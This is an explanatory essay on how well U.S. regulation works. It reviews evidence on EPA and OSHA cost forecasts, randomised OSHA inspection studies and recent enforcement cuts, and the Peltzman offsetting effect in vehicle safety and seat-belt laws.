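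More recent work finds a weaker tendency in the same direction. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarised the nine Resources for the Future case studies mentioned earlier and found, across 34 comparisons, a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) are more cautious in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They point out that the earlier reviews cover small, overlapping sets of rules, sometimes measure only part of the cost, and include many rules of little economic importance. They examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules, but only a few of the studies provided much information about a rule's total cost. Power plants are overrepresented because they report unusually detailed data. The clearest result is that, for nearly 70 percent of the rules,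 firms complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

### Why forecasts miss

Firms often find cheaper methods once they have to look for them. Harrington and colleagues describe a case in which officials expected a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and destroyed only three. When governments were planning to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet make the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners.

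Actual costs below industry's forecasts do not fully refute those forecasts. Years can pass between a rule's proposal and the date it takes effect, and firms use that time to look for alternatives. If the rule had applied at once, the high forecast might have been about right. An overly pessimistic warning may even have contributed to the delay that made compliance cheap.

Some cost reductions have nothing to do with the rule. Early industry forecasts for cutting sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Innovation and permit trading helped, but so did railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal east. Deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the programme, so part of the forecast benefit cannot be credited to it.

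The process of making a rule also pushes forecasts up. Agencies rely on industry for data, and a firm has little reason to work out the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never take effect. If a forecast is much too low, the firms that will have to pay complain and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same incentive to find a forecast that is much too high. Agencies also tend to soften rules at the last minute without updating the cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues contrast this with public construction and weapons projects, which are notorious for costing more than forecast. In those projects, the agency and its contractors both want the work to go ahead, so neither gains from pointing out that the estimate is too low.

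Agencies can also greatly underestimate costs, especially when they count on technology that doesn't arrive. The EPA's renewable fuel standard required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel, including advanced kinds that producers had barely begun to make. The supply developed slowly. Morgenstern reports that the price of the credits suppliers needed, an upper bound on the rule's effect on wholesale fuel prices, exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013. Speculation probably explains part of this, but typical prices were also well above the estimate. OSHA made a similar mistake with lead smelters, although the technology it counted on for controlling vinyl chloride did arrive.

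### What compliance spending leaves out

All of these comparisons cover mainly direct spending, such as the cost of buying and running equipment. Critics reply that the larger costs are indirect. For example, a firm that expects more rules may put off building a factory, and engineers who redesign a process to meet a standard have less time to invent something else. Harrington and colleagues list diverted management attention, disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation among the costs that official analyses leave out. They report, without endorsing it, the view of many observers that such costs might far exceed the ones that agencies count.

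An agency normally assesses each new rule by itself, but a firm has to comply with all of them at once. The experience of the lead smelters supports the critics on this point. The smelters faced OSHA's rule and several expensive EPA rules at about the same time, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had not properly appreciated the combined burden. Many small smelters closed under pressure from the rules and falling lead prices. More would probably have closed if OSHA had made the industry spend as much as the agency had forecast. A review of individual rules can also miss the growth of a whole programme. Critics often cite Superfund, which began as a plan to clean up a few notorious waste sites and became one of the country's largest environmental programmes.

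Firms' spending on compliance also excludes losses to consumers. The appliance standards in Morgenstern's review led to lower prices than forecast, and most measures of quality held up or improved. But front-loading washing machines were prone to mould, and their price didn't include the cost of cleaning them. The makers later had to compensate owners in a class action.

The finding that forecasts of total cost were often too high still holds despite these omissions, because the forecasts left out the same items. But the size of the omitted costs matters a great deal in judging whether a rule was worth its full cost. Models of the whole economy suggest that the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending. Adding 50 percent would raise the actual cost of the cotton dust rule from $82.8 million to about $124 million a year, still less than half of the forecast.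 However, no one has tested these models against real outcomes.

Researchers have tried to measure the hidden costs from factory accounts by estimating how much a plant's total costs rise when it reports another dollar of spending on pollution control. Harrington and colleagues cite two such studies. Joshi and colleagues (1997) found increases of up to $12 in the steel industry. Studying 11 industries, Morgenstern and colleagues (1998) found an increase of only 80 cents, which suggests that some of the spending also made production more efficient.

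The difference between 80 cents and $12 can determine whether a rule backfires. If a rule requires $10 million in direct spending for each life it saves, and each dollar of that spending costs the economy $12, the full cost is $120 million per life saved. Broughel and Viscusi estimate that at roughly $100 million, lost income causes as many deaths as the rule prevents, so this rule would cause more deaths than it prevents. At 80 cents per dollar, the full cost is $8 million, and the rule is well worth the money. The $12 estimate comes from a single industry, and the study of 11 industries seems a better guide to the typical rule. But neither covers workplace safety, and the evidence is too limited to rule out large hidden costs in particular cases.

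### Totals for the whole economy

One way to estimate this combined burden on the whole economy is to add up the cost forecasts for individual rules. OMB calculated in 2005 that the major rules issued since 1981 had added $117 billion a year in costs, in 2001 dollars. This total leaves out smaller rules and everything issued before 1981, including most of the early OSHA rules discussed above. It also reflects the errors in the forecasts.

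The other approach starts from the performance of the whole economy and produces much larger numbers. Crain (2005), in *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, a study for the Small Business Administration, put the cost at about $1 trillion a year. A later study by Crain and Crain raised this to $1.75 trillion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*, more than 70 percent of the later total came from economic regulation, which is separate from environmental and workplace rules. To estimate that part, Crain and Crain compared countries' incomes with their scores on an index of "regulatory quality" and calculated how much richer the United States would be with a better score.

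One of the index's creators objected that Crain and Crain had misunderstood it and that their figure was too high. *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2020) adds that their statistical model was misspecified and used opinion polls in place of actual costs. A country's income may also affect how well people think it is governed, so a correlation between the two doesn't show what regulation costs. The same article examines two estimates of the cost of economic regulation, $1.448 trillion from the Crains and about $399 billion from Crews, another critic of regulation. Because these estimates differ by more than a factor of three, neither is a firm basis for policy. In his 2006 review, Harrington called Crain's original report "deeply problematic".

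Even if the $1.75 trillion figure were correct, we could learn little about safety rules from it. Only $75 billion of it, about 4 percent, was for workplace safety and health, and that amount also included homeland security. Another $281 billion was for environmental rules. The total also leaves out the benefits of regulation, as does the $1.3 trillion in savings that officials claimed in 2026 for repealing vehicle emission standards.

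For the major rules in its 2005 report, OMB estimated benefits of $70 billion to $277 billion a year and costs of $34 billion to $39 billion. These are also forecasts, and OMB's own review suggests that agencies tend to overestimate benefits. If the true benefits were half as large as forecast, the low end of the range would only about match the costs, but the high end would still be more than three times the costs.

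## Workplace inspections, fines and standards

A workplace safety standard prevents injuries only if it changes what employers do. OSHA relies mainly on inspections and fines to bring about those changes, and most early studies found that these had little effect. Better evidence has since come from inspections that OSHA assigned by lottery. It suggests that an inspection reduces serious injuries at that workplace by several percent, but OSHA inspects so few workplaces that the direct effect on the national injury rate is small.

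### How OSHA tries to change conduct

Some OSHA standards prescribe equipment or methods, such as guards on machines. Others set a result, such as a maximum noise level, and let the employer decide how to reach it. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Inspectors usually arrive without warning, check the firm's injury log, tour the site and talk to workers. If they find a violation, OSHA orders the employer to fix it and can impose a fine.

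An employer may remove a hazard because an inspector orders it, or before any inspection to avoid a possible fine. Economists call the second effect deterrence. For most of OSHA's history, the fines a firm could expect have been tiny. Leeth calculates that in the late 1970s a firm had about a 1 percent chance of being inspected in a given year, and that an inspection led to about two citations with fines of at most $200 each. A firm that ignored the rules could therefore expect fines of at most about $4 a year (0.01 × 2 × $200).

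Congress raised the maximum fines sevenfold in 1990, but the average fine was still only about $1,000 in 2010. In 2011 federal and state programmes together had about 2,200 inspectors for eight million workplaces. Employers who appeal don't have to fix the hazard until the appeal is over, so OSHA often lowers a fine to get the hazard fixed sooner. The average reduction has been about 26 percent.

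Leeth argues that wages give firms a much stronger reason to be careful than fines do. He estimates that extra pay for dangerous jobs came to $50 billion to $100 billion in 2010, when OSHA's initial fines totalled less than $150 million. On this view, inspections matter most where workers can't see the danger or can't easily change jobs. One of his examples is a Missouri microwave popcorn factory whose former workers developed a rare lung disease from butter flavouring. Nobody had identified the risk, so the workers could hardly have demanded extra pay for it.

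### Why early studies found so little

OSHA began in 1971 by adopting about 4,400 existing standards, some of which had little to do with serious injuries. One specified the slope of the grain in wooden ladders, and another required ranchers to provide portable toilets for cowboys. In 1976 inspectors found a serious hazard in only 7 percent of more than 90,000 inspections.

Viscusi's 1979 study compared industries from 1972 to 1975 and found no significant effect of enforcement on injuries. Also in 1979, John Mendeloff used the relationship between injuries and the labour market before OSHA to predict what manufacturing injury rates would have been without it. The actual rates up to 1975 did not differ significantly from his predictions. Richard Butler's later study of deaths also found no significant effect, and most of its estimates pointed towards a slower decline after OSHA began.

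These results were partly due to a lack of data. When Viscusi extended his study to 1983, he found that inspections reduced injuries involving lost workdays by 1.5 to 3.6 percent. He saw no sign that OSHA had become more effective, and thought the extra years of data had made a small effect detectable. National averages can also hide an effect on particular injuries. Mendeloff found that injuries from being caught in machinery, which many early standards addressed, fell by 27 percent in 1975. But they were about a tenth of all injuries, so this reduced the total by perhaps 2 percent, too little to distinguish from other changes.

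Another difficulty is that OSHA sends inspectors where accidents have happened or workers have complained. Inspected workplaces are therefore more dangerous than others, so comparing the two groups can make inspections look useless or harmful. Comparing injuries before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, since injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

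Later studies tried to deal with this and got mixed results. Wayne Gray and John Scholz found that inspections with a fine reduced injuries by 22 percent over four years, using data from 1979 to 1985. Only about 9 percent of the plants had been fined, so the effect across all plants was about 2 percent. Gray and Mendeloff estimated that inspections with a fine reduced injuries by 19 percent in 1979–85, 12 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. They couldn't explain the decline, which came despite the higher maximum fines.

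Leeth concludes that OSHA has reduced injuries modestly at best, and that its compliance and enforcement costs appear to exceed its benefits. He doesn't recommend abolishing it, because researchers know too little about its effect on disease and about its voluntary programmes. His 2012 review predates the results of the largest lottery.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency chose between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that it did not choose. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, run from about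 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs. The researchers found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

The researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its inspections, so they built the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and other characteristics. Because the study was therefore not quite a randomised trial, the Department of Labor rated its causal evidence as "moderate" in a review. The department noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely. The researchers also measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, so the result doesn't depend on what employers chose to report to OSHA.

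The California result implies that injuries are 9.4 percent lower in each of five years, so they are also 9.4 percent lower over the whole period. A workplace that would have had 100 injuries a year would instead have about 91, or 453 over five years rather than 500. Leeth mistakenly adds the five yearly reductions together and objects that the total, 47 percent, is far more than earlier work had found. His objection that results from dangerous industries in one state may not apply elsewhere is stronger. He also points out that if OSHA inspects 1 percent of workplaces a year, even a 9.4 percent effect would lower total injuries by less than half a percent over five years.

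The federal lottery was much larger. From 1999 to 2014, a programme called Site-Specific Targeting used an annual survey to list the non-construction workplaces with the highest injury rates. Local OSHA offices often couldn't inspect their whole list, so they entered the number they could manage into a computer program, which picked workplaces at random.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funded research on the lottery, reports results for 13,251 establishments from 2001 to 2010. Selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3 percent over the year of selection and the next three years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if selection had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. OSHA inspected about 80 percent of the selected workplaces, so the estimated reduction at those it inspected was larger,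 at 4 percent, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later reported a larger figure from the same lottery, finding that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent.

| Federal lottery estimate | Years covered | Fall in serious injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of selection, pre-specified analysis | 4 | 3% |
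| Effect of inspection, pre-specified analysis | 4 | 4% |
| Effect of selection, 2023 paper | 5 | 3.5% |
| Effect of inspection, 2023 paper | 5 | 9% |

The two estimates for selection are almost the same. The 4 and 9 percent figures differ mostly because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. By the fourth year after selection, it had inspected 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 28 percent of the others. The 4 percent figure does not account for inspections of the unselected workplaces, so it understates the effect of an inspection.

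A rough correction divides the effect of selection by the difference in inspection rates. Over the five years, the share of workplaces that OSHA had inspected averaged about 50 percentage points higher in the selected group, so the corrected effect is 3.5 percent divided by 0.5, or 7 percent. The published figure is higher, so some of the remaining difference must come from the researchers' statistical model.

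The 3 percent figure deserves the most weight as evidence that inspections work at all, because Johnson and colleagues committed to their analysis in advance. They chose their method by assigning imaginary inspections at random 500 times and finding the approach that most reliably showed no effect. They later extended the follow-up period and altered the sample, and attributed these changes to details they learned while assembling the data. Their estimate of the effect of being selected for inspection has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from just above zero to about 7 percent.

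The 9 percent figure is a better estimate of the effect of one inspection, but it is no more certain, because it scales up the same small difference between the groups. It is also close to the California result, which came from different data. An effect between 4 and 9 percent seems a reasonable reading of the two studies.

Employers in the federal study reported their own injuries, and an inspection might have changed what they reported. In the 1980s, OSHA inspectors looked at a firm's injury log first and left if the rate was low. John Ruser and Robert Smith found that firms responded by under-reporting injuries by 5 to 14 percent. But when Johnson and colleagues left out workplaces that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being selected for inspection rose slightly, to 4 percent. Johnson and colleagues also focused on injuries serious enough to keep people off work, which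 are harder to hide.

Even the lower estimate suggests that these inspections were good value, before counting what firms spent on fixing hazards. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500. Preventing 0.8 injuries is therefore worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 about $128,000. An inspection would fail a cost-benefit test if it made a firm spend more than roughly $40,000 on fixing hazards on the lower estimate, or $125,000 on the higher one.

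### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by their injury *rate* two years earlier, which partly reflects luck at any one workplace. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Simply choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted *number* of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

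This is a simulation, and OSHA has not tried the method. But the researchers checked that the agency could have used it at the time. Models that used only data from 2001 to 2006 produced similar gains when applied to the lists for 2007 to 2010.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cutoffs for the lists. They found that crossing the cutoff for the highest-priority list raised the chance of an inspection by 23 percentage points. An inspection reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20 percent in the following calendar year. They found no effect in later years, and the improvement was clearest in manufacturing.

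A 20 percent reduction that lasts one year averages 4 percent a year over five years, which is consistent with the lottery results. If the effect fades after a year, OSHA would have to keep reinspecting workplaces to maintain it.

A separate trial of the same programme found no significant effect. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly assigned 2,520 workplaces to receive a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. Even with an additional cutoff study, they could rule out only that an inspection reduces injuries by more than 40 percent. They had expected a reduction of about 3 percent based on earlier research, so the result provides almost no evidence on whether inspections work.

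### Effects on other workplaces

The lottery estimates leave out any effect on firms that OSHA didn't inspect. If fear of an inspection makes many employers more careful, the total benefit could be much larger. Scholz and Gray estimated in 1990 that enforcement reduced injuries by 10 to 16 percent overall, and attributed more than nine-tenths of that reduction to deterrence. Smith replied that so large a fall would be obvious in national figures, and that inspections were so rare and fines so low that they were unlikely to deter many firms. Scholz and Gray also warned that their sample consisted of large, hazardous plants that OSHA visited unusually often.

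Johnson and colleagues looked for deterrence among workplaces that OSHA didn't select. Those just above a cutoff had faced a higher risk of inspection than those just below, but had no fewer injuries afterwards. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so firms couldn't respond to the higher risk.

Inspections seem to reduce serious injuries at other sites of the same company. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects*, found that an inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at a company's other sites by 2.2 percent over four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. They detected no effect on neighbouring workplaces with different owners.

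Publicizing fines appears to improve safety at other employers. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications press releases about large fines, generally those of at least $40,000 (Safety+Health, *'Regulation by Shaming'*). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the effects of cases just above and just below this cutoff, and found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much, at a cost of $3,400 each, or about $700,000 in total.

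The figure of 210 refers to compliance, not injuries, but it suggests that the early studies examined a threat few employers had noticed. Johnson's evidence indicates that employers worried about how their workers would react. The American Economic Association points out that press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

### What happens to firms after a fine

Critics of OSHA also argue that enforcement reduces employment. Neither lottery study found any effect on employment or business survival, but an average effect of zero could hide gains at some firms and losses at others. Watson (2025) finds signs of this in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, which matched about 3,600 plants that OSHA fined after their first inspection with 3,600 similar plants that OSHA inspected but didn't fine.

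Employment at plants fined less than $100 per worker rose by up to nearly 5 percent relative to unfined plants, but the gain later faded. Their annual probability of closure, normally about 1 percent, fell by half a percentage point. At plants with higher fines, employment was about 1 percent lower on average, and the probability of closure rose by about 0.7 percentage points.

Watson's explanation is that managers don't know the costs and benefits of every safety measure, so they overlook some that would pay for themselves. Preventing lead poisoning on a building site, for example, may require little more than washing contaminated clothes, and saves the employer money on absence and compensation claims. Protecting workers from the solvent methylene chloride requires expensive ventilation and monitoring. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride.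 If this pattern holds generally, fines tend to be low when fixing the violation benefits the firm and high when it benefits workers but costs the firm more than it gains.

High fines may also damage a plant's reputation. Watson finds that after a high fine, plants paid new employees about 4.4 percent more, with no sign that they were hiring more able people. The average earnings of all workers, however, didn't change after a fine of either size. This is hard to reconcile with Leeth's argument about wages, because a plant that becomes safer should eventually be able to pay less. Wages may be slow to fall, or workers may not notice the improvement.

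The evidence for these effects on firms is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. Averaged over the years after inspection, the rise in employment after low fines is only 1.7 percent and is not statistically significant. The average changes in employment and closures after high fines are not significant either. The fall in closures after low fines is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.07.

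Watson's own estimates of compliance costs, taken from the text of more than 200 standards, also count against this explanation, since standards with higher fines seemed slightly cheaper to meet. The explanation therefore depends on indirect costs such as lost productivity, for which Watson relies mainly on a study of mines. Plants with high fines may also have been badly run and already more likely to fail, in ways that the matching didn't capture.

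### Do the standards themselves matter?

An inspection could reduce injuries by enforcing a useful standard, or just by making managers pay attention to safety. Studies of small and medium-sized manufacturers favour the second explanation. Leeth describes work by Mendeloff and Gray on inspections with fines between 1992 and 1998. In the three years after these inspections, injuries that OSHA's standards address fell by 7 percent, while injuries that they don't address fell by 11 percent. Citations for missing machine guards had no effect on injuries from being caught in machines, though they were followed by fewer falls from a height.

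A later study of Pennsylvania firms found the same pattern. Citations over protective equipment reduced strains from overexertion, which such equipment does little to prevent. Both studies propose that a citation prompts managers to take safety more seriously in general. Some of these odd results may be due to chance, since the studies tested many combinations of types of citation and injury.

The content of a standard probably matters more when it targets a single, well-understood danger. Deaths from grain dust fires and explosions fell by nearly 60 percent after 1987, following a rule that gave firms some choice over how to comply. General attention to safety could have contributed, but the rule addressed the specific cause of the explosions.

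OSHA's 1989 lockout rule, which is similarly specific, requires workers who are servicing a machine to lock it in the off position, or tag it, so that nobody starts it by mistake. OSHA says that such accidents had been causing as many as 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. These figures are sometimes mistaken for the number of deaths and injuries the rule prevented, but they are only the most it could prevent. To measure the rule's effect, a study would have to compare these accidents with machinery accidents that the rule didn't cover.

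### The fall in enforcement since 2025

OSHA has recently cut back its enforcement. The number of inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). A hiring freeze that began in January 2023, under the Biden administration, contributed to the losses (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*). The agency's new head says he wants to start hiring again.

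Between April and September 2025, OSHA carried out 20 percent fewer inspections than a year earlier and issued over 40 percent fewer citations for wilful violations. Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026) reports these figures from data given confidentially to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. They imply about a quarter fewer such citations per inspection. Inspectors may have become more lenient, or they may have visited different kinds of workplace.

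Occupational Health & Safety (2026) warns that the decline may make workplaces less safe over time. The injury statistics that the government released in early 2026 can't show whether the cuts did harm, because they cover 2024, before the cuts. ISHN reports that 5,070 people died from injuries at work that year, 4 percent fewer than in 2023, and that the rate of non-fatal injuries was the lowest in 20 years.

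The lottery results allow a rough estimate of the effect of cutting inspections. OSHA carried out about 36,000 federal inspections in the 2015 fiscal year, so a 20 percent cut would mean about 7,000 fewer. If each would have prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a single year of cuts would cause about 17,000 extra serious injuries over that period, or 3,400 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the lottery covered unusually dangerous workplaces. Even so, 3,400 is only about 0.1 percent of the roughly three million injuries and illnesses that American employers record each year, which is too small a change to see in the national figures.

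If the cuts lasted five years, the extra injuries would build up to about 17,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of the total. The effect would be larger if employers who were already unlikely to be inspected also became less careful. Scholz and Gray's estimate implies that most of the benefit of enforcement comes from such employers, while Smith's criticism implies that very little does.

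## Vehicle standards and riskier driving

Since 1968 the United States has required new cars to meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as seat belts, brakes and airbags. People may drive less carefully in cars with this equipment, and NHTSA's standards can't prevent that. This response, called offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect, may have cancelled part of the benefit of some standards, but there is little evidence that it made vehicle standards as a whole do more harm than good.

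### How much offsetting a backfire requires

Engineers can estimate how much a device would reduce deaths if people drove exactly as before. The offset share is the part of that reduction that riskier driving cancels. The device's actual effect is then:

Net reduction = engineering reduction × (1 − offset share)

If a device would cut deaths by 20 percent with no change in driving, and riskier driving offsets a quarter of that reduction, deaths fall by 15 percent. Deaths stay the same if riskier driving offsets the whole reduction, and rise only if it offsets more than that.

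Suppose 100 people a year die on the roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. A new device cuts a car occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20 percent but does not protect pedestrians.

| | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No device | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Device, same driving | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| Device, 10% more crashes | 70 | 22 | 92 |
| Device, 19% more crashes | 76 | 24 | 100 |
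| Device, 30% more crashes | 83 | 26 | 109 |

If drivers have 10 percent more crashes of every kind, the extra crashes offset about half of the device's benefit. The device still saves eight lives, but two more pedestrians die, so some of the danger has moved from people in cars to people outside them. The device would increase total deaths only if crashes rose by more than 19 percent.

David Henderson points out on Econlib that the theory predicts some offsetting, but not necessarily complete offsetting. He recalls slowing from 65–70 miles an hour to 55 while his young daughter unbuckled her belt to fetch a book. He also argues that faster driving benefits the driver by saving time. A full calculation of net benefit would count both the time saved and the added danger to everyone else.

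### Peltzman's study and its critics

Peltzman criticised drug regulation in 1973, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recounts. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975) then examined equipment that the government had begun to require in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields and padded instrument panels.

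Peltzman used data from before 1966 to estimate how the death rate varied with income, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then projected what the rate would have been in later years without the rules, and found that the actual rate was about the same. Of his results, he was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a line that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes. Deaths among car occupants had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. Peltzman explained this by arguing that drivers balance the time they save by driving "intensely" against the expected cost of a crash, so they drive more intensely if a crash becomes less dangerous to them.

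By this account, riskier driving offset nearly all of the rules' safety benefit. This is evidence that the rules left total deaths about the same rather than raising them. Pedestrians and motorcyclists were worse off, although motorcyclist deaths also depend on how many people ride.

The study depends on an accurate projection because the effect of the standards may have been small. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a 2015 paper based on NHTSA's evaluations, Kahane estimated that safety equipment prevented only 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, when many older cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. An error of a few percent in the projected death rate could hide a benefit of that size.

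Estimates of the offset share also depend on how much engineers expected the equipment to reduce deaths, so an overly optimistic forecast can be mistaken for riskier driving. Suppose deaths fell by 4 percent. If engineers had expected a 20 percent drop, the estimate would be that drivers offset 80 percent of the benefit. If engineers had expected a 5 percent drop, the estimated offset would be only 20 percent.

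Critics soon attacked the projection itself. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which appeared with a reply, reports that some variables were chosen arbitrarily, some were correlated with one another, and important factors were missing. When reconstructed, the equations proved too unstable to use for prediction. Peltzman's comparison across places gave different results from his comparison over time, and his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents.

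Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected the conclusions. He argued that no evidence supported Peltzman's theory of driver behavior, and that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among people in crashes. The second point is weaker than it looks, because studies of people in crashes can't detect offsetting. The instability of the equations is a more serious problem for Peltzman, because without a reliable projection he couldn't estimate what would have happened without the rules.

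Other economists repeated the analysis with different data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no offsetting. Peltzman's result therefore seems to have come largely from his particular data and equations.

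Better protection does lead drivers to take more risks in at least some settings. Henderson cites a 2010 study of American stock-car racing by Pope and Tollison, who found that compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to drive faster when they are better protected, yet even they ended up much safer.

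### Seat-belt laws

State laws requiring seat belt use provide a better test because states adopted them at different times, starting in the mid-1980s. Researchers can therefore use difference in differences. They count all road deaths, so their results include the effects of any change in how people drive.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on belt use in every American jurisdiction and found that the laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4 to 6 percent between 1983 and 1997. If belts had made drivers more reckless, deaths among people outside the car should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Anderson, Liang and Sabia replicated the result in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and added data up to 2019. They found reductions of 5 to 9 percent for laws that let police stop a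 driver just for not wearing a belt.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, contrast these results with studies of crash tests and police reports, which typically find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent. They think these larger figures are badly biased because the data include only people who crashed. A driver's risk of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash, and crash reports can be used to estimate only the second. Suppose a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent, but belted drivers crash 20 percent more often. Their overall risk falls by only 34 percent (0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66), but crash reports still show a 45 percent reduction.

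Selection may also inflate estimates of how well seat belts work, because careful drivers are more likely to wear them. In 1986 Leonard Evans tried to avoid this bias by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car, and estimated that belts cut the risk of death by 42 percent. Maheshri and Winston object that people who ride with someone whose belt habits differ from their own are not typical.

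The objection to crash data is sound, but the contrast between 45 percent and 5 percent greatly exaggerates the bias. The 45 percent is the effect of wearing a belt, while the 5 percent is the effect of a law, which changes what only some people do. Suppose a law raises belt use from 50 to 60 percent, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 percent. Even if drivers take no more risks than before, occupant deaths fall only from 77.5 to 73 percent of what they would be if nobody wore a belt, a reduction of 6 percent. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things but don't think this can explain the gap, though it could explain much of it.

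Cohen and Einav accounted for the change in belt use and still found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA assumed, so the change in use doesn't explain the whole shortfall. One possible reason is that the people who obeyed the new laws were less likely to crash than those who still refused to wear belts. In that case, a law would save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drove differently.

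Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 percent. But the size of the decline depends heavily on the end date. In Kahane's figures, deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by about a third between 2000 and 2012, when belt use was 86 percent. People also drove less in the last few years of that period, so neither comparison isolates the effect of belts.

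Maheshri and Winston also argue that states made seat belts compulsory too soon. Nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed such laws in a 1984 poll. In 1995, when 49 states had some kind of belt law, about a third of motorists still didn't wear belts. Maheshri and Winston infer that for many people the time and bother of fastening a belt outweighed the benefit. The laws could have been too burdensome in this sense even if they saved many lives. But the argument assumes that people judged a small risk correctly, and it leaves out the costs that an unbelted driver's injuries impose on others. The later rise in belt use also suggests that the bother was slight for most people, or that it wore off.

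### Airbags, antilock brakes and newer devices

The strongest modern evidence of offsetting comes from early airbags and antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Maheshri and Winston report that their 2006 study with Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the protection from these devices. That would mean an offset share of about one, as in Peltzman's study, so it supports the claim that safety measures have no net effect more than the claim that they backfire.

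Riskier driving seems a more plausible response to better brakes than to airbags. Drivers can feel that a car stops well and get used to leaving less space, and Henderson notes that later studies found drivers with antilock brakes following other cars more closely. An airbag does nothing noticeable until a crash. But people who expect to take risks may also choose cars with more safety equipment, and researchers have to separate that choice from any change in driving caused by the equipment.

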